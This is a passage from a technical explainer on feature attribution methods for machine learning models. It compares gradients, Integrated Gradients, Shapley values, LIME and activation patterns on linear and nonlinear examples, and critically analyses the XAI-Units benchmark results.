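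Liu and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by imitating real datasets. For a table of wines with 11 measurements and a quality rating, they drew artificial wines from a normal distribution with the same correlations between measurements, then rated them with a model fitted to the real wines. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1, the artificial measurements differed from the real ones by 0.20 on average and the ratings by 0.23. Models trained on the two versions also received similar attributions on the same real wines. The researchers could then compute exact Shapley values on the artificial version, which isn't possible with the real table. The normal distribution preserves correlations between pairs of measurements but can't reproduce skewed values or more complicated dependence, and a model trained on real data may use both.

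Zhang and colleagues defend simple tests on different grounds. They use theirs to detect failure, because a method that fails under controlled conditions is unreliable in harder ones. Passing does not guarantee that a method is reliable. How far a failure generalizes depends on its cause. An unsuitable baseline or a bad segmentation can also mislead an analyst on real photographs, and Zhang and colleagues show examples from a network trained on ImageNet in which both choices change the map. A failure caused by an unusual arrangement of handcrafted weights may not occur in trained networks. They concede that their networks do not fully resemble trained ones, and they did not test transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

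Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test an attribution method on their own data before using it to explain the real model. The developer plants a known feature, randomises the labels so that only this feature predicts them, trains a network of the same type and checks whether the method finds the feature. For the X-ray network, the planted feature could be a timestamp. The test uses the real images and architecture, but it requires extra training, and the developer must still guess what kind of artefact to plant. The guess matters because SHAP detected a large watermark better than a faint one in their experiments, and people are most likely to overlook the faint ones.

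## Linear models: where the methods agree and where they do not

Linear models are the easiest case for attribution because the weights are visible in the formula. Most contribution methods give identical scores on them when they use the same baseline. Disagreements come from the choice of baseline, correlations between features, and features that improve predictions without carrying information about the target.

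### Deriving the scores

Take $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. The slope for feature $i$ is $w_i$ at every input, so the gradient method returns $w_i$.

Integrated Gradients averages this slope along the line from the baseline to the input. Every slope on the line equals $w_i$, so the score is $w_i(x_i - x_i')$, and a single step computes it exactly. DeepLIFT's multiplier across a weighted sum is the weight, which gives the same score. For the Shapley value with a fixed baseline, the change in output when feature $i$ joins a set $S$ is

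$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = w_i(x_i - x_i')$$

for every $S$, because all the other terms cancel. The average of these identical changes is again $w_i(x_i - x_i')$. If the analyst averages the output over the data instead of fixing a baseline, and the features are independent, each absent feature contributes its mean $\mu_i$ and the score becomes $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$.

Occlusion measures only one of these changes, where every other feature is present, so it agrees too. Input×Gradient returns $w_i x_i$, the feature's contribution relative to a baseline of zero. LRP returns almost the same number because it multiplies $w_i x_i$ by $f(x)/(f(x)+\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is small.

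Taimeskhanov and Garreau's conditions for attribution methods explain why so many methods give the same formula on linear models. For a model with the single term $w_i x_i$, completeness and a zero score for irrelevant features give feature $i$ the whole difference in output, $w_i(x_i - x_i')$. The scores for a sum of models are the sums of the scores for each model, so the same formula holds for every feature in the full linear model. The gradient gives a different result because it does not satisfy completeness.

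LIME's result depends on its settings. Suppose that the analyst replaces removed features with reference values $r_i$. The output for a mask $z$ is then

$$f(x_z) = f(r) + \sum_i w_i(x_i - r_i)\,z_i,$$

which is already a line in the masks. A regression with an intercept and no penalty reproduces this line exactly, however it weights the masks, as long as it has enough different ones. LIME therefore returns the contributions $w_i(x_i - r_i)$. To recover $w_i$ itself, the analyst can add random noise to the raw feature values and fit the surrogate to those values. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, cite a proof by Garreau and von Luxburg that LIME's coefficients are approximately proportional to $w_i$ when it samples from a normal distribution.

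Penalties in LIME's regression distort these results. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives a squared penalty as the default for images. If all masks are equally likely and have equal weight, adding $\lambda\sum_i \phi_i^2$ to the mean squared error divides every score by $1 + 4\lambda$, which preserves the ranking. A penalty of $\lambda\sum_i |\phi_i|$ instead moves every score towards zero by $2\lambda$, stopping at zero. With $\lambda = 1$, contributions of 6 and −2 become 4 and 0, so LIME gives a score of zero to a feature that the model uses.

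### Changing only the baseline

The model $f(x) = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + 0x_3$ outputs 4 at the input (2, 1, 5). The table shows the gradient and the contributions from three baselines.

| Scores | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | −2 | 0 | – |
| Contributions from (0, 0, 0) | 6 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Contributions from (1, 1, 5) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Contributions from (2, 0, 5) | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

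With a baseline of zero, $x_2$ has the second-largest contribution. With the baseline (1, 1, 5), its contribution is zero because the input and the baseline have the same value of $x_2$, so it ties with $x_3$, which has no effect on the model. With the baseline (2, 0, 5), $x_2$ has the largest contribution. The model and the input are the same in every row, and each set of contributions adds up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline.

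A contribution of zero can therefore mean either that the model doesn't use the feature or that the feature equals its baseline. The gradient distinguishes the two cases, but it depends on the units of measurement. If someone records $x_1$ in centimetres instead of metres, its weight and gradient both fall by a factor of 100. The contribution stays the same because the distance from the baseline grows by the same factor.

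### Correlated features

When features are correlated, interventional and conditional Shapley values differ. Interventional values average over the overall distribution of the absent features, while conditional values average over their distribution given the values of the present features.

The two versions can differ even for the model $f(x) = x_1$. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standard normal with correlation 0.8, and the input is (1, 1).

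| Features present | Interventional $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.8 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The difference is in the third row. Someone who knows only that $x_2 = 1$ should expect $x_1$ to be 0.8, so the expected output rises from 0 to 0.8. Averaging over the two orders of arrival gives the conditional values

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(1 - 0) + (1 - 0.8)\bigr] = 0.6, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.8 - 0) + (1 - 1)\bigr] = 0.4.$$

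The interventional values are 1 and 0. The conditional version gives $x_2$ 40 per cent of the credit, although the model does not use it. If the two features were perfectly correlated, each would get half.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes the resulting dispute as one about "indirect influence". Adler and colleagues think detecting such influence is useful. For example, if a lender's model uses postcodes but not ethnicity, a conditional score for ethnicity could alert an auditor that postcodes are a substitute for it. Merrick and Taly find it paradoxical to credit a feature that cannot change the output, and show that interventional values never do so.

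Researchers also disagree about whether to use interventional or conditional values. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional values for almost every purpose, arguing that conditional values confuse association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values for risk management. They object that interventional values require running the model on combinations of features that never occur, and can give highly correlated features implausibly large scores.

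A second linear model illustrates their objection. Let $f(x) = 6x_1 - 5x_2$, where the two features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.99. At (1, 1) the output is 1. The interventional values are 6 and −5, while the conditional values are 0.555 and 0.445. The large interventional scores describe the formula correctly, but they refer to changing one feature while the other stays fixed, which almost never happens in the data. Unfamiliar inputs are otherwise less of a problem for linear models than for neural networks, because the formula shows exactly how linear models behave there.

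Conditional values are also harder to compute. The interventional values of a linear model require only its weights and the feature means, while conditional values require a model of how the features depend on each other. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) lists this requirement as their disadvantage. Errors in the dependence model carry over to the scores. In the example with $f(x) = x_1$, an analyst who estimated the correlation at 0.6 instead of 0.8 would report 0.7 and 0.3.

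Chen and colleagues call interventional values "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data", and choose between them according to the purpose. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) reports that conditional values identified more of the true underlying variables in a study of gene expression in blood cancer. This supports using conditional values to study the disease, but not to determine which features the model uses, because they can give substantial credit to a feature with a weight of zero.

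### Suppressor variables

Suppressor variables raise the opposite problem, because the model does use them although they are unrelated to the target. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two channels of a brain recording. One channel contains the signal of interest $s$ and a strong disturbance $d$, such as the heartbeat. The other picks up only the disturbance:

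$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

The model $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$ recovers $s$ exactly. The second channel does not contain $s$, but the model must subtract it to remove the heartbeat from the first.

Suppose that $s = 1$ and $d = 2$, so the channels are 3 and 2 and the output is 1. The gradient gives scores of 1 and −1. The contributions from a baseline of zero are 3 and −2, so the channel without the signal receives two fifths of the total absolute attribution. If $s$ and $d$ are independent standard normal variables, the conditional Shapley values are 1.25 and −0.25, which makes that share smaller but not zero. The share isn't zero because $x_2$, though uninformative about $s$ on its own, determines $s$ exactly once $x_1$ is known, and the conditional Shapley value counts that contribution. Wilming and colleagues also found, in 2023 derivations, that both versions of the Shapley value credit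 the suppressor in a two-class problem.

A suppressor can even have the largest weight in the model, in which case ranking the features by weight puts an uninformative one first. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues constructed two classes that differ in their average value of $x_1$ but not of $x_2$. The label has a correlation of 0.83 with $x_1$ and 0.04 with $x_2$. The best linear classifier nevertheless gives $x_2$ twice the weight of $x_1$, which raises the correlation between the label and the model's output to 0.92.

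Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, argue that giving credit to such a feature is a false positive. They propose that a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the target, because people read attributions this way. Suppose a blood marker indicates a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women, while the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level. A doctor who sees a high score for sex may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease.

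The remedy that Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues propose for linear models is the activation pattern, which scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output:

$$a_i = \mathrm{Cov}\bigl(x_i, f(x)\bigr) = \sum_j \mathrm{Cov}(x_i, x_j)\,w_j$$

In the two-channel example, the output is $s$. Its covariance with $x_1$ is the variance of $s$, and its covariance with $x_2$ is zero, so only the channel that contains the signal gets a nonzero score. The pattern is a single list of scores for the whole dataset, so it doesn't explain individual predictions. PatternLocal, a method by Gjølbye and colleagues, adapts the idea to individual predictions of nonlinear models.

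Wilming and colleagues compared activation patterns with common attribution methods in a 2021 benchmark. They generated 100 datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels, and trained linear classifiers on them. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners of the images and the disturbance in the upper left and upper right, so the upper right corner contained only suppressors and noise. With the strongest signal, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate. Activation patterns separated the signal pixels from the rest almost perfectly, while LIME's median AUC levelled off at around 0.6, slightly above the 0.5 expected from a random map. LRP and a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations had moderate scores. LRP gave the upper right corner more importance than the lower left, where the signal was undisturbed.

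These results show that attribution scores are a poor guide to which pixels carry information about the class. The methods may still have described the classifiers accurately, because the ground truth came from the data and the classifiers did need the suppressors.

### The dispute over crediting a suppressor

In $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$, raising $x_2$ by one while holding $x_1$ fixed lowers the output by one. On this view, an explanation that gives $x_2$ a score of zero leaves out half of the formula. Sundararajan and colleagues' sensitivity axiom requires that if an input and its baseline differ in only one feature and have different outputs, that feature receives a nonzero score. The model outputs 1 at the input (3, 2) and 3 at the baseline (3, 0), so any method that satisfies the axiom must give $x_2$ a nonzero score.

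Activation patterns can also produce false positives when they are used to describe the model. For the earlier model $f(x) = x_1$, with a correlation of 0.8 between the features, the pattern is 1 for $x_1$ and 0.8 for $x_2$. The score of 0.8 is a reasonable measure of association, but changing $x_2$ has no effect on the model's output.

Much of the disagreement concerns what it means to change $x_2$. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) consider a close variant in which $x_1 = y - x_2$ and the model outputs $x_1 + x_2$, which equals the target $y$. They state that interventions on $x_2$ would not affect the output. This is true if the intervention acts on the physical source of $x_2$, because $x_1$ then changes by the opposite amount, but false if it alters only the recorded value of $x_2$.

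Wilming and colleagues concede in their 2021 paper that scores for influence on the output may help with debugging, but they maintain that such scores give limited insight because correlated features cannot vary independently in normal use. An equipment failure can change one feature without the other, however, and developers need to prepare for that. Suppose $s$ is either 1 or −1, $d$ is standard normal, and the two-channel model classifies by the sign of its output. The model is always correct while both channels work. If the second channel fails and reads zero, the output becomes $s + d$ and accuracy falls to about 84 per cent. A developer can see this risk from the weight of −1 on $x_2$, but not from the activation pattern, which is zero for that channel.

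The proposed criterion also has difficulty with features that matter only in combination. Suppose the label is 1 if two fair coins land on the same side and 0 otherwise. Neither coin alone is associated with the label, but together they determine it. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that information may lie entirely in the dependence between features, and leave such cases to later work. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023), a set of tests that includes nonlinear tasks, widens the criterion to include features linked to the target by construction.

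The case against crediting suppressors is therefore strong when the scores are meant to describe the target, but a score of zero for $x_2$ would be wrong when they are meant to describe the model. It is unclear how often this distinction matters in practice, since Wilming and colleagues say the effect of suppressors is hard to estimate and probably varies between fields.

### Debugging, scientific discovery and advice

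A developer debugging a linear model can start with the weights, because a weight of zero proves that the model doesn't use that feature directly. A nonzero weight doesn't explain why the model uses the feature, but comparing the weight with the activation pattern narrows down the possible reasons.

| Weight | Covariance with the output | Likely meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| not zero | not zero | the model uses a feature associated with its output | $x_1$ in $x_1 - x_2$ |
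| not zero | zero | possible suppressor | $x_2$ in $x_1 - x_2$ |
| zero | not zero | unused, but correlated with features in use | $x_2$ in $f = x_1$ with correlation 0.8 |
| zero | zero | unused, with no linear link to the output | an unrelated column |

Suppressors and confounders call for different repairs. A confounder is associated with the target only through some outside cause, such as the data collection method. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained image networks on photographs in which 80 per cent of the dogs but only 20 per cent of the cats had a watermark. The networks' AUC was 0.92 on similar photographs and 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. Networks trained with the watermark on half of each class scored 0.89 on both test sets. Removing a confounder can make a model more reliable in new conditions, whereas removing the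 suppressor $x_2$ from the two-channel model would put the heartbeat back into its output. Distinguishing a confounder from a genuine sign of the target requires knowledge of how the data came about, because both have nonzero entries in the first two columns of the table.

For scientific discovery, a feature's association with the target matters more than its weight. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues contrast a surgeon deciding where to cut with an engineer building a brain-computer interface. The engineer wants the most accurate estimate of a patient's mental state and should use whatever channels improve it. A surgeon who relied on that model's weights could remove tissue unrelated to the function in question and miss the tissue involved in it. Brain researchers now use activation patterns for this reason. For instance, *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*,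 a study of magnetic brain recordings, converts its classifier weights into patterns before comparing brain regions. A high pattern score can suggest what to test, but it shows only association, so establishing causation still requires an experiment.

Someone affected by a decision may want to know why the model produced its output, how to change that output, or how to change the real outcome. Interventional scores with a stated baseline suit the first question. In the blood marker example, two patients with the same marker level but different sexes receive different results, so an honest explanation has to mention sex. It should also say that the model uses sex to interpret the marker, so that the patient doesn't mistake sex for a cause of the disease.

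Conditional scores can mislead a person who wants to change the model's output. If a lender's model is $f(x) = x_1$ and $x_2$ receives a score of 0.4, an applicant might work on improving $x_2$, which would not change the output. The weights show which changes would affect the output, but not whether those changes are possible or beneficial. For the two-channel model at (3, 2), the nearest input with an output of zero is (2.5, 2.5), which requires changing the suppressor as much as the informative feature. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe and colleagues warn that such recommendations apply only to the model's output. Treating a symptom may lower a predicted risk without affecting the disease, so medical advice needs evidence of the treatment's effect on the patient.

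## Nonlinear models: saturation, thresholds, cancellation and interaction

On a nonlinear model, contribution methods can disagree even when they share a baseline, because slopes vary from input to input and features can change each other's effects. The table gives the scores of four methods for five small functions, using a baseline of zero. The plain gradient gives the same scores as Input×Gradient in every row.

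| Behaviour | Function and input | Change in output | Input×Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Exact Shapley values | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared saturation | $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ at (1, 1) | 1 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 0, 0 |
| Cancellation | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 2x_2)$ at (1, 1) | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | ½, −½ | 0, −1 |
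| Product | $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1) | 1 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 1, 1 |
| XOR | $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$ at (1, 1) | 0 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |

### The design of XAI-Units

Jun Rui Lee and colleagues released *XAI-Units*, a benchmark that tests attribution methods on such behaviours, in June 2025. They modelled it on software unit tests, each of which checks one small part of a program on its own. Each tabular test pairs generated data with a network whose weights they set by hand to produce a single behaviour, such as one feature cancelling another. The benchmark also contains image and text tests.

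For comparison, they trained a second network on each dataset, with three hidden layers of 100 ReLU neurons. Each dataset had 2,600 rows for training, 400 for validation and 1,000 for testing the attributions. Most tests have ten features, and the cancellation test has ten more that do the cancelling. They ran seven method variants from Captum, an open-source attribution library: DeepLIFT, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP, Shapley values estimated from sampled feature orders, and LIME with and without a penalty on large coefficients. They ran everything in five trials with different random initialisations.

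The correct scores came from ablation, which resets features to a baseline, usually zero. When features interact, these scores depend on the order in which the features are reset.

The table shows the average results on the handcrafted networks. The threshold column measures how much the scores change when the input changes slightly, and the other columns give the mean squared error. Lower is better in every column.

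| Method | Linear | Cancellation | Interaction | Meaningful zeros | AND | OR | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.896 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 11.899 | 0.094 | 3.287 | 1.896 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.896 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.352 | 2.089 |
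| Sampled Shapley values | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.825 |
| LIME, no penalty | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.000 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 1.972 |
| LIME, penalty | 0.005 | 0.092 | 0.090 | 0.004 | 0.058 | 0.059 | 2.796 |

Every method did well on the linear test, where only penalised LIME had a visible error.

DeepLIFT, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients have identical results in four columns, as the formulas predict for a ReLU network with no biases and a baseline of zero. Scaling the input by a positive number scales the output by the same number, so the slopes are constant along the line from zero to the input, and averaging them in Integrated Gradients gives the same result as Input×Gradient. DeepLIFT's ratio at each neuron also equals the ordinary slope, because every neuron is at zero for the baseline. The three methods are therefore equivalent in these columns, and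 their agreement is not independent evidence.

### Saturation and thresholds

The first row of the opening table is Sundararajan and colleagues' example of saturation, in which the gradient misses a contribution of 1. Occlusion recovers that contribution but fails when either of two features is enough to saturate the output. Suppose two smoke detectors each have a reading of 1 and the alarm level is their sum, capped at 1. Removing either detector leaves the alarm level at 1, so occlusion gives both a score of zero. Integrated Gradients gives each detector ½, because the sum reaches the cap halfway along the line from the baseline. The Shapley value is also ½ each, because the first detector added contributes 1, the second contributes 0, and the two possible orders are averaged.

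The Boolean OR test is a larger version of this example. It codes true as 1 and false as −1, and the output is 1 if any of the ten inputs is true. The correct scores divide the change of 2 in the output equally among the true inputs and give false inputs zero. If four inputs are true, for example, each gets ½. In the AND test, the false inputs instead split the change equally when the output is false. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had no error on either test.

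Input×Gradient's error of 0.094 on AND is close to the error from giving every feature a score of zero, which is about 0.092 if each input is equally likely to be true or false. Several false inputs usually hold the output at false, so the slopes are flat. On OR, its error was 3.287, so the handcrafted network must have steep slopes at inputs where the function itself is saturated. Its error on OR was only 0.066 for the trained networks, which suggests that the large error comes from the hand-set weights.

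Thresholds cause the opposite problem: a tiny change to the input produces a large change in the scores. Lee and colleagues use the example $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 100)$. As $x$ moves from 99.99 to 100.01, the output rises from 0 to 0.01. Input×Gradient jumps from 0 to 100.01, while exact Integrated Gradients rises from 0 to 0.01. A coarse approximation of the integral can still give a score that is far too large. With 50 evenly spaced points that end at the input, only the last lies above the threshold, and the score is about 2. Checking completeness would reveal this error, because the output changed by only 0.01.

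The threshold test has no correct scores to compare against. It records the largest change in a method's scores after slight changes to the input, and sampled Shapley values were the most stable at 0.825. Stability is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a method that returned the same scores for every input would be perfectly stable but useless. Methods that draw random masks are also at a disadvantage on this test, because their scores can change between runs even when the input doesn't.

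### Zero as a meaningful value

A heart rate of zero is one of the most important readings for a medical model, but an attribution method with a baseline of zero treats it as carrying no information. Lee and colleagues built their "pertinent negatives" test around this case and say that attribution methods should ideally give a nonzero score to a feature whose zero value is informative.

An alarm that computes $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 2x)$ outputs 1 when the heart has stopped ($x = 0$) and 0 when it is beating ($x = 1$). For a stopped heart, every contribution measured from a baseline of 0 is 0, because the feature equals its baseline. With a baseline of 1, the normal state, the stopped heart contributes $f(0) - f(1) = 1$, the alarm's full output.

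The test defines a feature's correct score as the model's output minus its output after the feature is reset to zero. If the feature is already zero, the reset changes nothing, so the correct score is zero. A method can therefore give a stopped heart no credit and still have no error, which means that methods gain nothing on this test by solving the problem.

Input×Gradient's error of 11.899 comes from features with a value of 1. In the alarm example, a beating heart lowers the output from 1 to 0, so its contribution is −1. The slope at $x = 1$ is zero, so Input×Gradient gives 0. Integrated Gradients averages a slope of −2 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half, which gives −1. The result is good evidence that Input×Gradient can miss large effects, but the test provides little information about pertinent negatives themselves.

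### Cancellation

Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a patient's risk of death. A normal temperature usually lowers the predicted risk, but not if the patient has just taken a drug that reduces fever. In $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 2x_2)$, let $x_1$ represent a normal temperature, $x_2$ a recent dose of the drug and $f$ the reduction in predicted risk. The reduction is 1 with a normal temperature alone and 0 with both features.

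Integrated Gradients gives both features zero because the sum inside the ReLU is negative along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The Shapley value averages each feature's effect over the two orders in which the features can change from 0 to 1. If temperature changes first, it raises the output by 1 and dose then lowers it by 1. If dose changes first, neither feature affects the output. The Shapley values are therefore ½ for temperature and −½ for dose. Both methods' attributions add up to zero, so we can't use completeness to choose between them.

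The gradient-based methods had an error of 0.175 on the cancellation test, compared with 0.055 for sampled Shapley values. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to zero gradients, and the worked example supports this. However, the limitation is specific to this path and baseline. With (1, 0) as the baseline, which keeps the same temperature but removes the dose, Integrated Gradients gives the dose a score of −1. This baseline also fits the question a doctor would probably ask, which is how the drug changed the prediction.

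Part of the difference in error also comes from how the test defines the correct scores. The cancelling feature always comes last, so the correct scores in the example are 1 and −1. Shapley values are off by 0.5 on each score, and gradient-based methods are off by 1, so the squared error for Shapley values is a quarter as large. Even exact Shapley values would therefore have an error of about 0.044, a quarter of the 0.175 for gradient-based methods. Most of the reported 0.055 is thus due to the choice of order.

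### Interaction

The product and XOR functions both contain an interaction, but Shapley values and Integrated Gradients show only that the product's features matter. At (1, 1), each feature of $x_1x_2$ gets ½, while each feature of XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two features is 1, gets zero. Yet changing either XOR feature from 1 to 0 would change the output from 0 to 1.

In the Shapley calculation for XOR, the feature added first raises the output by 1 and the one added second lowers it by 1, so each averages to zero. Integrated Gradients averages a slope of $1 - 2\alpha$ along the line, which is positive in the first half and equally negative in the second, so it also gives zero. More samples or steps would not help, because the output at (1, 1) equals the output at the baseline, and any complete method that treats interchangeable features alike must then return two zeros. Occlusion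 gives −1 to each feature, which correctly indicates that both matter, but its scores add up to −2 rather than 0.

The interaction test in *XAI-Units* uses a different kind of interaction, in which a yes-or-no feature $c$ sets the weight of a continuous feature $x$. For example, salary might count more towards a credit score for old applicants than for young ones. Suppose the weight is 1 when $c = 0$ and 3 when $c = 1$. At $x = 2$ and $c = 1$, the output is 6.

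| Order of arrival | Credit for $x$ | Credit for $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| $c$, then $x$ (correct scores in the interaction test) | 6 | 0 |
| $x$, then $c$ (the order used in the cancellation test) | 2 | 4 |
| average of both (Shapley values) | 4 | 2 |

The correct scores therefore give the yes-or-no feature zero, even though switching it off would cut the output from 6 to 2. Exact Shapley values cannot match these scores. Sampled Shapley values had an error of 0.073, but this mostly measures disagreement with the chosen order.

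The choice of order also affects which method performs best. The controlling feature comes last in the cancellation test and first in the interaction test. If Lee and colleagues had used the interaction test's order for cancellation, the correct scores for a cancelled pair would have been 0 and 0, which is what the gradient-based methods return. These two columns therefore don't show that gradient-based methods handle interactions well and cancellations badly.

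The gradient-based methods' perfect score on interaction also depends on how the network behaves between the two valid values of $c$. Two functions can implement the same weights for values of $x$ between 0 and 50:

$$f_1 = (1 + 2c)\,x, \qquad f_2 = 3x - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 100c)$$

Both equal $x$ when $c = 0$ and $3x$ when $c = 1$. At $x = 2$ and $c = 1$, Integrated Gradients assigns 4 to $x$ and 2 to $c$ for $f_1$. For $f_2$ it assigns 6 and 0, because the ReLU stays off along the line from the baseline. The Shapley values are 4 and 2 for both functions, because they use only $c = 0$ and $c = 1$, where the functions agree. The network diagrams in *XAI-Units* include "extreme outlier" weights, which suggests that its handcrafted networks contain switches like the one in $f_2$. If so, the 0.000 reflects the switch more than interactions in general.

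### KernelSHAP's sample budget

KernelSHAP and sampled orders estimate the same Shapley values, yet KernelSHAP's error on the cancellation test was more than eight times as large. Lee and colleagues attribute the poor results of KernelSHAP and LIME to their linear surrogates, which fit nonlinear outputs badly. This explanation is incomplete for KernelSHAP, because with all possible masks its coefficients equal the exact Shapley values no matter how nonlinear the model is.

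The number of masks is a more likely cause. Lee and colleagues do not state how many model runs they used, but *Quickstart*, the XAI-Units tutorial, runs methods with Captum's default settings unless the user overrides them. The text of Captum's *KernelShap* page gives the default as 50 model runs, but Captum's source code sets it to 25. The full and empty masks use two of these, which leaves 23 random masks. The cancellation test has 20 features, so the regression has 21 unknowns, including the intercept. The full and empty masks fix two of them, and the 23 random masks must determine the other 19. With only four spare masks, the regression is very sensitive to which masks are drawn.

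Sampled orders used many more model runs than KernelSHAP, although both methods default to 25 samples in Captum. In Captum's *Shapley Value Sampling*, each sample is an order in which the algorithm adds every feature in turn, so 25 samples with 20 features take about 500 model runs, compared with 25 for KernelSHAP. *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) points out that KernelSHAP estimates all the scores at once, so the comparison is not quite as uneven as those counts suggest. Running time is a poor guide to the number of model runs. In the tutorial's cancellation example, KernelSHAP took about ten times as long as sampled orders even though it ran the model on fewer altered inputs.

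That example, which has only three continuous features and the three features that cancel them, also partly tests the explanation. The behaviour and the linear surrogate are the same as in the main test, but the surrogate now has only five unknowns to fit from 23 random masks. KernelSHAP's error was 0.045, compared with 0.031 for sampled orders and 0.142 for DeepLIFT. Its error was nearly three times DeepLIFT's in the main test but less than a third of it here.

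The Boolean tests provide further evidence because they involve no dispute over the order in which inputs are added. If the baseline has every input at the opposite extreme, the inputs that share the credit are interchangeable, so the exact Shapley values match the correct scores and any error comes from estimation. For 25 sampled orders, the standard variance formula predicts an error of about 0.012 on AND, close to the reported 0.010. KernelSHAP's error was 0.355, almost four times the error from giving every input a score of zero.

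KernelSHAP's errors come from interactions combined with too few masks, so a small budget does no harm on some models. Like LIME without a penalty, sampled KernelSHAP is exact when the output is linear in the masks and the sample contains enough different masks, as *Shapley Values* (2025) proves. The output of every additive model is linear in the masks, however curved its individual terms are. This explains why KernelSHAP had no error on the linear test. Its zero error on the test with meaningful zeros is consistent with an additive network.

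Other software uses much larger defaults. Seldon's *KernelSHAP* page gives a default of $2M + 2{,}048$ masks for $M$ features, or 2,068 for ten features. Only 1,022 masks exist for ten features, excluding the full and empty ones. *RelShap* (2026) reports that KernelSHAP evaluates every mask instead of sampling when the allowed number exceeds the number that exist, which makes the scores exact. Rerunning the *XAI-Units* tests with that many masks would show whether the reported errors come from using too few. Until someone does, the errors are best read as results for one library's default setting.

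*Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) criticises KernelSHAP for giving no guidance on how many masks to sample, and proposes estimating the variance during the run. The variance of an unbiased version is inversely proportional to the number of samples, as it is for sampled orders, so an analyst who finds a typical error of 0.5 with 25 masks would need about 2,500 to reduce it to 0.05. *shapr* (2025), a package for conditional Shapley values, automates a similar check. It draws an initial set of masks, estimates the variance of the scores by resampling them, and adds masks until the variance is small enough.

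### Trained networks

Lee and colleagues expected larger errors on the trained networks, because a trained network may not behave exactly as the correct scores assume. Errors were generally larger, but those of the gradient-based methods were smaller on the cancellation test. The last row gives the network's own mean squared error in predicting the output.

| Method | Linear | Cancellation | Interaction | Meaningful zeros | AND | OR | Threshold |
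|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.003 | 0.061 | 0.089 | 0.351 | 0.045 | 0.033 | 17.510 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.006 | 0.108 | 0.124 | 0.953 | 0.066 | 0.066 | 96.579 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.084 | 0.345 | 0.044 | 0.034 | 17.943 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.002 | 0.574 | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.187 | 0.180 | 4.652 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.001 | 0.068 | 0.074 | 0.218 | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.999 |
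| LIME, no penalty | 0.001 | 0.253 | 0.104 | 0.247 | 0.072 | 0.063 | 55.196 |
| LIME, penalty | 0.006 | 0.113 | 0.093 | 0.230 | 0.076 | 0.068 | 2.825 |
| Network's prediction error | 0.006 | 0.160 | 0.032 | 1.100 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

On cancellation, Integrated Gradients' error fell from 0.175 to 0.060, about the same as for sampled Shapley values. Lee and colleagues speculate that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so fewer of the gradients vanish at once. Biases may also contribute. In $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 2x_2 + ½)$, the neuron is active for the first half of the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so Integrated Gradients gives ½ and −1 instead of the two zeros it would give without the bias. There is no direct evidence for either explanation. The trained networks also predicted the cancelled outputs with an error of 0.160, so the correct scores are only approximately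 correct for them.

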